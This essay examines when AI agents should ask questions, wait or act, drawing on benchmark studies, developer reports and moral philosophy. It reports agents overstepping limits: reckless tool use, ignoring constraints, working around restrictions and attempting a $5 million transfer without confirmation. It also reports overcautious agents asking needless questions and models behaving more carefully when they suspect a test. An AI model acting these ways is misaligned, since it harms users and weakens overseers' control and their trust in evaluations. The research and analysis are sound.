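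The models, mostly from 2025, hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored higher when the researchers overrode their decisions by applying the formula to their stated confidence. GPT-5 nano's score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0.

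Even with the formula, every model scored below 0, the score for declining every question. The formula cannot lose points on average when confidence is accurate, so the models' confidence must have been too high. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence, for example, was 89%, and its calibration error was about 50 percentage points. The models also failed to use the confidence they had.

Other experiments had mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one in which leading models did decline more often as the penalty grew, though not at the best rate. The models made better choices when researchers split the problem into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In several other experiments, the way researchers offered the option to decline mattered more than the penalty.

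### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Unlike a model taking an exam, a programming agent at work can ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. With each increase in complexity, people also interrupted it more often, but the agent's own stops rose faster.

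Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users were also more likely to let it run without approving each action, doing so in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic explains that as people gain experience, they stop checking every action and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong.

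| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
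| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

These frequencies do not show whether the questions were needed. If complex tasks contain four times as many gaps as simple ones, an agent that asks only twice as often on complex tasks misses a larger share of their gaps. An agent that stopped to ask questions at random steps would also ask more during complex tasks, because they take more steps.

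The reasons for the stops and interruptions help a little in judging whether the agent asked at the right times. An agent without a password usually cannot continue, so most of the stops for access were probably necessary. Stops to let the developer choose between approaches, the largest category, are much harder to judge, because the developer may care a great deal or may be happy with either. Some people who interrupted to supply context might not have needed to if the agent had asked for it.

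Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect the figures. A Claude model sorted the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check its sorting. Deciding at random whether the agent asks would give a clearer answer, at least for work that is easy to undo.

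### Gaps that appear only during the work

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the gaps themselves. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and put three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information. For example, one database task requires a count of "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

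An agent usually has to start work before it can notice these gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated human, a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question matched a gap, the simulated human gave the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

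Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

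The table gives percentages. An agent succeeds if at least one of three attempts solves the task.

| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when it must decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 87 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 | 17 | 23 | 38 | 29 |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 60 | 47 | 53 |
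| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Programming: GPT-5.3 Codex | 72 | 3 | 26 | 69 | 36 |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 Pro | 64 | 2 | 31 | 61 | 38 |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 7 | 38 | 57 | 42 |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 12 | 36 | 28 | 28 |

Across both kinds of task, success fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agent had to decide whether to ask. Part of this drop comes from the scoring. An agent has to resolve every gap to succeed, so it can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. On a task with four gaps, the average for database tasks, an agent that resolved each gap independently 62% of the time would resolve all four in only 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once 38% of the time, which is also Opus 4.6's success rate.

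The GPT models seldom detected missing information, and they went ahead on wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 often did detect it. In 45% of its failures to follow what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-5.3 Codex was last with 4.3. The scores are unlabeled, but they appear to be percentages of the 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. When the best models must decide whether to ask, they now succeed about as often as the models of early 2026 did with full information.

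It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from better judgement. Newer models are also better at programming, and Scale Labs has published 200 of the tasks, so developers could have trained models on them. Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original paper, which suggests that the testing conditions changed. Comparing scores within the leaderboard is therefore more reliable than comparing them with the paper's.

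An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. With the standard settings, GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 3%. On the leaderboard, where both models run in a research program called SWE-agent, their scores are 40% and 42%. Trinh and colleagues found that some commercial programs strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has finished planning.

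The researchers then instructed the agents to ask. Codex's success rose to 53% when they told it that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, while Claude Code's best result was 15%. Claude Code responded more when the researchers stopped it from inferring the answer from existing code.

These instructions would be less helpful in ordinary use. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps that the agent can fill only by asking, so "you will fail if you do not ask" is always true there. The benchmark has no complete requests, which would need no questions, so it cannot measure how many needless questions the same instructions would produce.

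### When the right move is to change nothing

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite situation with FixedBench. They gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to check the code and leave it unchanged, although changes to tests and documentation didn't count against the agent. The agents could run the code, and the fix was the latest entry in its history.

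The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. They often didn't try to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after finding that it already worked. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions made a much larger difference. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the models on 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, where leaving the code alone was a mistake. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model left the code alone.

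| Instruction | Fixed code: Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed code: GPT-5.4 mini | Badly fixed code: Sonnet 4.6 | Badly fixed code: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

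The last instruction prevented many needless edits, but it also made both models more likely to ignore bugs that still needed fixing. It did no harm on bugs that nobody had tried to fix. Perhaps the agents saw a recent change meant to fix the bug and did not check it carefully enough.

With either instruction, both models were slightly more likely to leave code alone when it was badly fixed and still needed work than when it was properly fixed. The two sets of tasks are not matched, since the 150 badly fixed bugs are unusually hard, and the models solved only about a quarter of them even from a fresh start. But an instruction that raises both rates by similar amounts has mostly made the agent less willing to act, without making it better at telling when to act.

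### Putting a price on each missing fact

HiL-Bench and FixedBench count every mistake equally. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Ask2Decide that measures how much each missing fact matters. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The agent receives a request and some records, while a human or simulated operator knows several facts that the records lack. Because the tasks are mathematical problems, a program called a solver can find the best plan with or without each fact.

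A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The loss of any other plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The price of not knowing fact h is its regret:

regret(h) = min over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)

Regret is the loss of the safest plan in its worst case. Suppose the best routes cost 100 if a driver can stay out all day and 120 if the driver must return early. The early-return routes work in both cases and are at worst 20% too expensive. The other routes fail completely if the driver must return early. The early-return routes are therefore the safest plan, and the regret is 0.2.

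A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. If the agent knows the other facts, its regret is therefore 0, and it has no reason to ask about the price.

Tang and colleagues pair facts that change the best plan with controls, called twins, that sound just as important but don't change it. In one task, two vehicles give people rides. The fact that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, but its twin, that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, does not. An agent that asks indiscriminately should discover both kinds of fact equally often.

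A fact's regret can also depend on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's early return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. As with the two colleagues travelling to Edinburgh, an agent that evaluates facts one at a time can miss important ones.

The table gives results for four models from 2026. The last two columns count only facts that the agent asked about before its first plan.

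| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 2% | 0% |

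When the models had to find the facts by asking, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact. Asking more questions was not enough. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average but covered only 24% of the relevant facts and 21% of the twins. The agents had a solver, so they could have tried out different possibilities and asked about the ones that changed the plan, which Tang and colleagues suggest as a method for future agents.

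Much of the difference in how agents ask is hard to see in the final plans, which come after up to two rejections. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing and still reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan as their main score, which is the right choice when a bad plan does harm as soon as someone acts on it. If a dispatcher reviews every plan before the drivers leave, the final plan matters more, and letting the dispatcher correct a draft may be better than asking a dozen questions.

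### Which facts to ask for, and in what order

Several missing facts may be useful only in combination. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* using MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, the researchers know k, the smallest number of facts that is sure to determine the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers always identifies it, so k is 3. A lucky agent may need only one fact, since an animal with gills must be the shark.

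Huang and colleagues score whether the agent has gathered enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is right. This prevents a lucky guess from being mistaken for good questioning. In an earlier medical test, a fairly small model got 60% to 70% of cases right from incomplete information without asking any questions.

The models, most of them from 2025, nearly always recognised that something was missing. In only 0.6% of cases in the logic problems did they say that nothing was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right pair in more than 40% of those problems, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little.

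A bad first question did little harm if the second one was good. For 12 of 14 models, such conversations gathered enough information almost as often as those that started well, with a difference of at most 5 percentage points. With the same number of questions, models usually did better when they could read each answer before choosing the next question. This is a reason not to send every question in one message, but each extra message interrupts the person again. Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome, so their results can't show when reading each answer first is worth the extra interruptions.

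The order of questions mattered in the medical problems, where one finding determines what to check next. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct diagnoses, even when they collected every fact they needed.

Success also depended on how well a model used the answers it got. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished game of Twenty Questions and had each guess the object. Stronger models guessed correctly more often from the same answers. An agent may therefore fail even after asking good questions, and in that case training it to ask more would not help.

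### What the scores leave out

The four ticket purchases show how the choice of measure affects which agent looks best. The traveller's preference is missing in all four, so any question about it counts as relevant under Ask-F1, but asking is worthwhile in only two.

| Policy | Correct moves | Ask-F1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 2 of 4 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Always buy | 2 of 4 | 0% | 3.0 |
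| Make the better move each time | 4 of 4 | 67% | 0 |

The assistant that always asks scores higher on Ask-F1 than the one that makes no mistakes, because the second assistant deliberately leaves two gaps open. This is not a serious problem within HiL-Bench, because Elfeki and colleagues chose gaps that block the task and that an agent cannot guess, and their simulated human replies at once. But a developer who used Ask-F1 to judge a booking assistant would reward it for asking about exchangeable tickets and for waiting four hours to save 2.

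Counting correct moves is no better, because it gives the assistant that always asks the same score as the one that always buys, even though the one that always buys loses more than seven times as much.

Regret takes stakes into account, and it could also account for delay if late plans scored worse. Ask2Decide doesn't penalize delay. An agent may exchange up to 15 messages with the operator, and the number it uses doesn't affect its score. Ask2Decide's regret also ignores probability. It is the same whether a driver has to return early once a year or every other day, though an agent should be much more likely to ask in the second case.

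A more basic limitation is that someone must know the best plan. A solver can calculate the best delivery routes, but nobody can calculate the best wedding speech. For tasks like speechwriting, testers can still use simpler decisions in which the better move is clear.

### A test built from matched pairs

A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in the stakes, in whether the action is reversible, or in how long a reply takes. An agent with good judgment should switch moves when the change makes a different one better. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) already provides part of such a test, with 48 pairs in which a single feature changes. For example, one case might move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, while the other deletes it permanently. The agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

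Pochampally compared ten models' choices with those of three computer science students. A crude rule that mostly checked for risky words agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's choice changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this. An agent can therefore agree well with human labels without responding to the factors that should affect its choice.

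Writing pairs that differ in only one way is hard. A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes fell from 42 percentage points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100. These figures are rough because few pairs remained, but they show how much flawed pairs can distort a result.

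Tests should also have agents do the task rather than comment on it. When Pochampally showed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite an action to judge, the model chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases. When it had to carry out the same tasks with tools, it stopped to ask in 4.2%. All ten models asked less when they acted. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a test that only asks models for opinions will probably make them look more careful than they are.

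Testers can model a test on the ticket purchases. They give the agent the facts, such as that the fare is exchangeable or that the traveller is in a meeting until six, but don't tell it what to conclude. Explicit rules would make the test too easy, since the three models that Pochampally gave a written policy followed it at least 97% of the time. The agent then works with a simulated booking site and a clock, so that a slow reply delays the purchase. Gulati and colleagues controlled when information arrived, but none of the tests in this section varies how long a person takes to answer a question.

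For each case, the agent's loss is the value of the best move minus the value of the move it made. The tester should report the loss from acting too soon separately from the loss from asking, checking or waiting too much, so that readers can weight the two errors differently. For the four purchases, an assistant that always asks has an average loss of 0 from acting too soon and 0.4 from asking too much. One that always buys has an average loss of 3 from acting too soon and 0 from asking too much.

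People will disagree about the exact values, but the right answers in a good pair of cases hold across a wide range of them. With the exchangeable fare, buying is better than asking if the interruption subtracts more than 0.4. With the expensive mistake, asking is better than buying if the interruption subtracts less than 12, and better than buying nothing, which is worth 0, if it subtracts less than 10. An assistant should therefore buy in the first case and ask in the second if the interruption subtracts between 0.4 and 10. Testers can discard pairs whose right answers hold only for a narrow range of values.

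The test also needs pairs of cases that differ conspicuously but have the same better move, like the twins in Ask2Decide. Some DelegationBench cases describe harmless actions in alarming words, such as permanently deleting a disposable file, and others describe harmful actions in mild words, such as "removing" a thesis. An agent that reacts only to the words will fail these cases.

Testers should run each case several times and in several wordings, because one model in Pochampally's study changed how often it acted by 52.5 percentage points when the same question came in a different format. They will also have to write most of the irreversible cases themselves, because only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. Testers should score what the agent tried to do, even if something stopped it. *AgentAbstain* describes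 an agent that attempted an implausible $5 million transfer without confirmation and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

### Simulated users and models that suspect a test

Running thousands of cases with real people is expensive, so testers usually have a language model play the user. Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones by having 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it. People often just said the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left the fact out of only 7% of its replies.

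When the agent worked with the simulated operator, 48.5% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% when it worked with people. Its final plans failed less often with the simulated operator (6.1%) than with people (7.6%). The simulation therefore made the agent look worse at asking questions but slightly better at recovering from a bad first plan.

Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies more closely and leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Final plans made with this operator were about as good as those made with people. Tang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for first plans, which they use for their main score. On a slightly different set of tasks, 16 of 24 first plans failed with the new operator and 14 of 24 with the ordinary one, so imitating human replies more closely may not have made the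 main score more realistic.

The human sessions were also artificial. The participants were not experts in the planning tasks, so the researchers gave them notes and optional hints. Operators were supposed to answer only questions about something specific, which ruled out "Is there anything else I should know?" In HiL-Bench, that question would probably get the reply "irrelevant question". A real dispatcher might answer it by mentioning that a driver has to be back at ten, so a test that forbids such questions may underrate an agent that would ask them.

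Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and may then be more careful than usual. An obvious clue is a human colleague who always replies instantly or only ever says "irrelevant question". Matched pairs reduce this problem if the model is equally suspicious in both cases, because the suspicion then affects both choices. But a case about wiping a company's only backup looks more like a test than one about deleting a temporary file. A model could ask about the backup because it thinks someone is watching, and evaluators could mistake this for a response to the stakes.

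Testers can partly check whether an agent is reacting to the test itself by making high-stakes cases look ordinary and comparing how often the agent mentions a test in each of two paired cases. If it asks about the backup only when it mentions a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. An agent may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so developers should compare the results with how often the same agent asks about similar actions in ordinary work. That comparison also needs care, because Anthropic could not always tell whether the riskiest actions in its own records were real or part of someone's test.

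## Whether mistakes of action should count for more

A test can report the loss from acting too soon separately from the loss from asking too much, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. The calculations so far weight them equally, so ten pounds wasted on the wrong ticket counts the same as ten pounds lost because the fare rose while the assistant waited. Many people would say the wasted ticket is worse, because the assistant caused the loss.

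The case for extra caution has five premises:

1. A wrong action does harm, while waiting leaves things as they were.
2. Wrong actions are harder to undo.
3. If the assistant waits, useful information will arrive.
4. The assistant's confidence is unreliable.
5. One policy runs in millions of conversations, so its errors repeat.

The conclusion is that an assistant should act only when it is nearly certain.

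This would require a very large difference in weight. Let L be the loss from wrongly acting, B the loss from wrongly holding back, and w the number of times more heavily the first counts. If the assistant can learn nothing more in time, it should act when its confidence is above the doctors' treatment threshold with this weight added:

p = wL / (wL + B)

If the two losses are the same size and have equal weight, the threshold for acting is 50%. Doubling the weight on wrong actions raises it to 67%. A threshold of 99% requires a weight of 99, which means the assistant would let the traveller lose £98 by waiting to avoid a £1 loss from acting. The premises have to support a weight close to that, which takes more than a mild preference for care.

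### Doing harm and allowing it

If the fare is rising or the train is filling up, the situation gets worse while the assistant waits. The first premise then rests only on the moral claim that doing harm is worse than allowing the same amount of harm to happen.

Philosophers have argued about this for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objects that a difference can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them.

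Warren Quinn defends the distinction in another way. He argues that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped, so harming someone requires a stronger justification. Smith and Jones can still be equally bad, because neither has any justification.

Quinn's version supports the cautious side best, but it gives little reason for caution about train tickets. The traveller asked the assistant to buy one, knows that it might choose badly, and bears the loss whether the mistake comes from acting or from waiting. The right not to be harmed matters much more for people who never agreed to the risk. If the only way to get the traveller a seat is to cancel a colleague's reservation, the assistant should need a far better reason than a small gain on average.

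Failing to act can also be a way of doing harm, rather than merely allowing it. The encyclopedia gives Philippa Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up, though philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. People are also often responsible for harm they allow, such as the death of houseplants they were supposed to water. An assistant that has agreed to book a ticket and lets the deadline pass is responsible in much the same way.

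People may nonetheless feel that holding back is safer when it isn't. In one experiment in Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate a child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted a rate of 9 in 10,000, but most gave a figure well below that. Refusing a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 would double the child's risk of death.

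Ritov and Baron call this omission bias. In their view, the distinction between acts and omissions is sometimes relevant, but people also apply it where it isn't. Connolly and Reb challenge this research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* Even if Ritov and Baron are right, a bias in some decisions doesn't prove that doing and allowing are morally equal. It does mean that a designer's feeling that waiting is safe is poor evidence until somebody has worked out what would be lost by waiting.

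Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a broader objection about health and environmental regulation. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature holds that activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Sunstein argues that every option has such effects, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. Regulators who applied the precautionary principle strictly could neither approve the drug nor withhold it.

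Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. A wasted £80 ticket will probably bother the traveller and the assistant's developer more than an £80 discount that expired while the assistant waited.

This still leaves room for some precaution. Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending a lot, as with insurance. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* contrasts the strict principle with a weaker one that covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which has similar wording, governments facing such threats may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This supports acting before one is sure, so even a well-known statement of precaution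 doesn't favour waiting in general.

### Lost chances and missing answers

Wrong actions are often hard to undo, but waiting can be too. An assistant loses nothing by putting off deleting a file that it could delete just as easily next week, but if it puts off buying one of the last two seats on a train, it may lose the chance to buy one.

The third premise fails when nobody can supply the missing information, as with a traveller who has never thought about fares. People may hold back even then. Ritov and Baron found that participants became even more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children who would die from the vaccine belonged to a particular risk group, although the overall death rate was the same and no test for the group was available. They point out that it would normally be sensible to find out whether a child is in the group before deciding. Here that was impossible,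 so the group's existence should have made no difference. An assistant that holds back because something important is unknown should be able to name a person or record that could settle it, and a time by which it expects to know.

### Unreliable confidence

Good evidence supports the fourth premise. In the exam experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, models were far too sure of their answers. But a model with unreliable confidence can be either too sure or not sure enough, and the right response depends on which.

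In the ticket example, when a wrong fare is worth 0, asking is better if the chance of choosing correctly is below 90%. Suppose one assistant reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. It buys, which is worth 8, when asking would have been worth 9. Another reports 80% confidence but is right 95% of the time. It asks, which is worth 9, when buying would have been worth 9.5. The second assistant underestimates its own accuracy, so telling it to be more careful would make its decisions worse.

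In a single decision of this kind, the assistant should change its 80% estimate only if it has a reason to think the estimate is too high or too low. If it thinks its true chance of being right is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, the average is still 80% and buying is still worth 8.

For current models on hard questions, there is such a reason, and developers should lower the models' confidence to match their record. This differs from a general rule of caution, because a corrected assistant will rightly ask more often before buying non-refundable tickets but will still buy exchangeable ones without asking.

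General caution also reduces the number of correct answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when neither could look anything up. The newer model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

### One policy in millions of conversations

Repeating a decision over a million bookings can't change whether wrong purchases or needless questions cause the larger loss, because it multiplies both losses by a million. A policy that buys the wrong fare for one traveller in a hundred will do so 10,000 times. In the example of the exchangeable fare, asking is worse than buying by 0.6 per booking, or 600,000 over the million.

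The premise has force when mistakes do more harm together than separately. If thousands of assistants misread the same notice and cancel their users' tickets within an hour, the rail company may be unable to restore them all before the trains leave. Shared caution can go wrong in the same way. If every assistant waits for the same announcement, other buyers may take all the cheap seats. A developer can reduce both dangers by trying a new policy on a small group first.

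Scale also makes it certain that somebody will come to harm, which is a problem for anyone who gives special weight to doing harm. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) describes a related problem about the distant effects of ordinary behaviour. One might answer that unforeseeable benefits are as likely as unforeseeable harms. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill object that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm, so the benefits may not make up for the harms. For an assistant with millions of users, this reasoning would also count against asking questions, because among a million messages, one will probably distract a driver. It seems more sensible to conclude that the extra weight must be modest than that the assistant should do nothing.

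### Evidence that agents overreach

Someone who accepts all these objections could still favour caution because of how agents behave now. On this view, the theory describes an agent with good judgement, and leaning towards asking is a reasonable correction for agents that rush ahead. The coding agents in HiL-Bench and FixedBench support this view, since they often acted on wrong assumptions or changed code that already worked.

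Anthropic looks for this behaviour in an automated audit. For its September system card, one model played an investigator that put the tested model into simulated situations, some of them with real tools on isolated computers. The investigator worked from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and ran about 4,100 sessions with each tested model. Another model then scored the behaviour. Besides over-refusal, Anthropic measures two kinds of what it calls inappropriate uncooperative behaviour:

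- Reckless tool use means taking consequential actions for the user that go beyond the request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.
- Ignoring explicit constraints means disregarding appropriate limits that the user or the operator has spelled out.

Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints significantly less than earlier models, but it was similar to other recent models in uncooperative behaviour overall, so there is no sign of a comparable improvement in reckless tool use. Anthropic also found that the model was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to act without a required approval. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic takes the audit results as weak evidence that the model is overeager to complete tasks rather than trying to gain control.

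An older comparison suggests that developers can greatly reduce destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But in a test based on Claude Code sessions with part of the transcript already filled in, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Neither test estimates how often models act destructively in ordinary use.

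The audit scores have the same limitation. Anthropic writes that they are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios its staff chose. It also says the audits give little coverage to very long tasks and to agents working together, where overreach could well be more common.

The tested models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that such suspicion appeared to shape a choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its replacement, Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour. If it makes the models more careful, they overreach more in real use than in the audit.

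This evidence supports caution about particular actions rather than about acting in general. Reckless tool use involves exceeding the request and risking damage that is hard to reverse, so a rule against doing both at once would address it directly. An agent that ignores an explicit limit already has the information it needs, so asking more questions wouldn't help. The audit's three measures of uncooperative behaviour leave out needless questions, so they can't show which of the two errors now does more harm.

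### What the developers' documents require

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to act only when nearly certain. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that failing to help has downsides in most cases, though it is sometimes justified. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh possible harms against the benefits of acting, including educational, creative, economic and emotional value.

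OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detailed instructions about uncertainty. The assistant should generally assume that a user has the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and avoid trivial questions. If the user's intent is unclear, it should offer either an answer that works under several readings or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification where appropriate. When it can act in the world and doesn't know what the user wants, it should err on the side of caution by limiting the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

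Under the rules on side effects, the assistant should likewise prefer actions that are easy to reverse, ideally ones it can reverse itself, and make a backup before an irreversible step. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

OpenAI also requires a scope of autonomy, an understanding between user and assistant about what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In the example of a business trip to London, the assistant sends a single message before booking anything, saying that it will assume non-stop flights, spend up to $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours, and asking for corrections. After that, it may not go outside the agreed scope without approval, even if that seems best for the user.

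This last rule is much stricter than weighing gains and losses, but it limits what the assistant is permitted to do, not how confident it must be. Within the scope, the assistant can act on reasonable guesses. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to approving everything. Asking for confirmation then no longer protects anyone, since users approve harmful actions as automatically as harmless ones.

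### Three positions and a sleeping user

Three positions remain after these objections. The first is to weigh losses from acting and from holding back equally. The second is to give extra weight to irreversible harm, whether acting or holding back causes it. The third is a general presumption that the assistant should ask before it acts, unless it has a good reason not to.

Suppose it is eleven at night and the traveller is asleep. They have reserved a place on a walking tour after the Edinburgh meeting, and the £600 balance is due by midnight. Their assistant can use their card and has instructions to look after the trip, but the two have never discussed this payment. The tour is full, so an unpaid place will go to someone on the waiting list, and the operator gives no refunds. From recent messages, the assistant is 80% sure that the traveller still wants to go. If they do, losing the place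 would leave them £300 worse off, after counting the £600 they would keep. If they don't, paying would waste £600.

With equal weights, the assistant should pay if it is more than 67% sure. It is, so it pays. On average, this leaves the traveller £120 better off than doing nothing.

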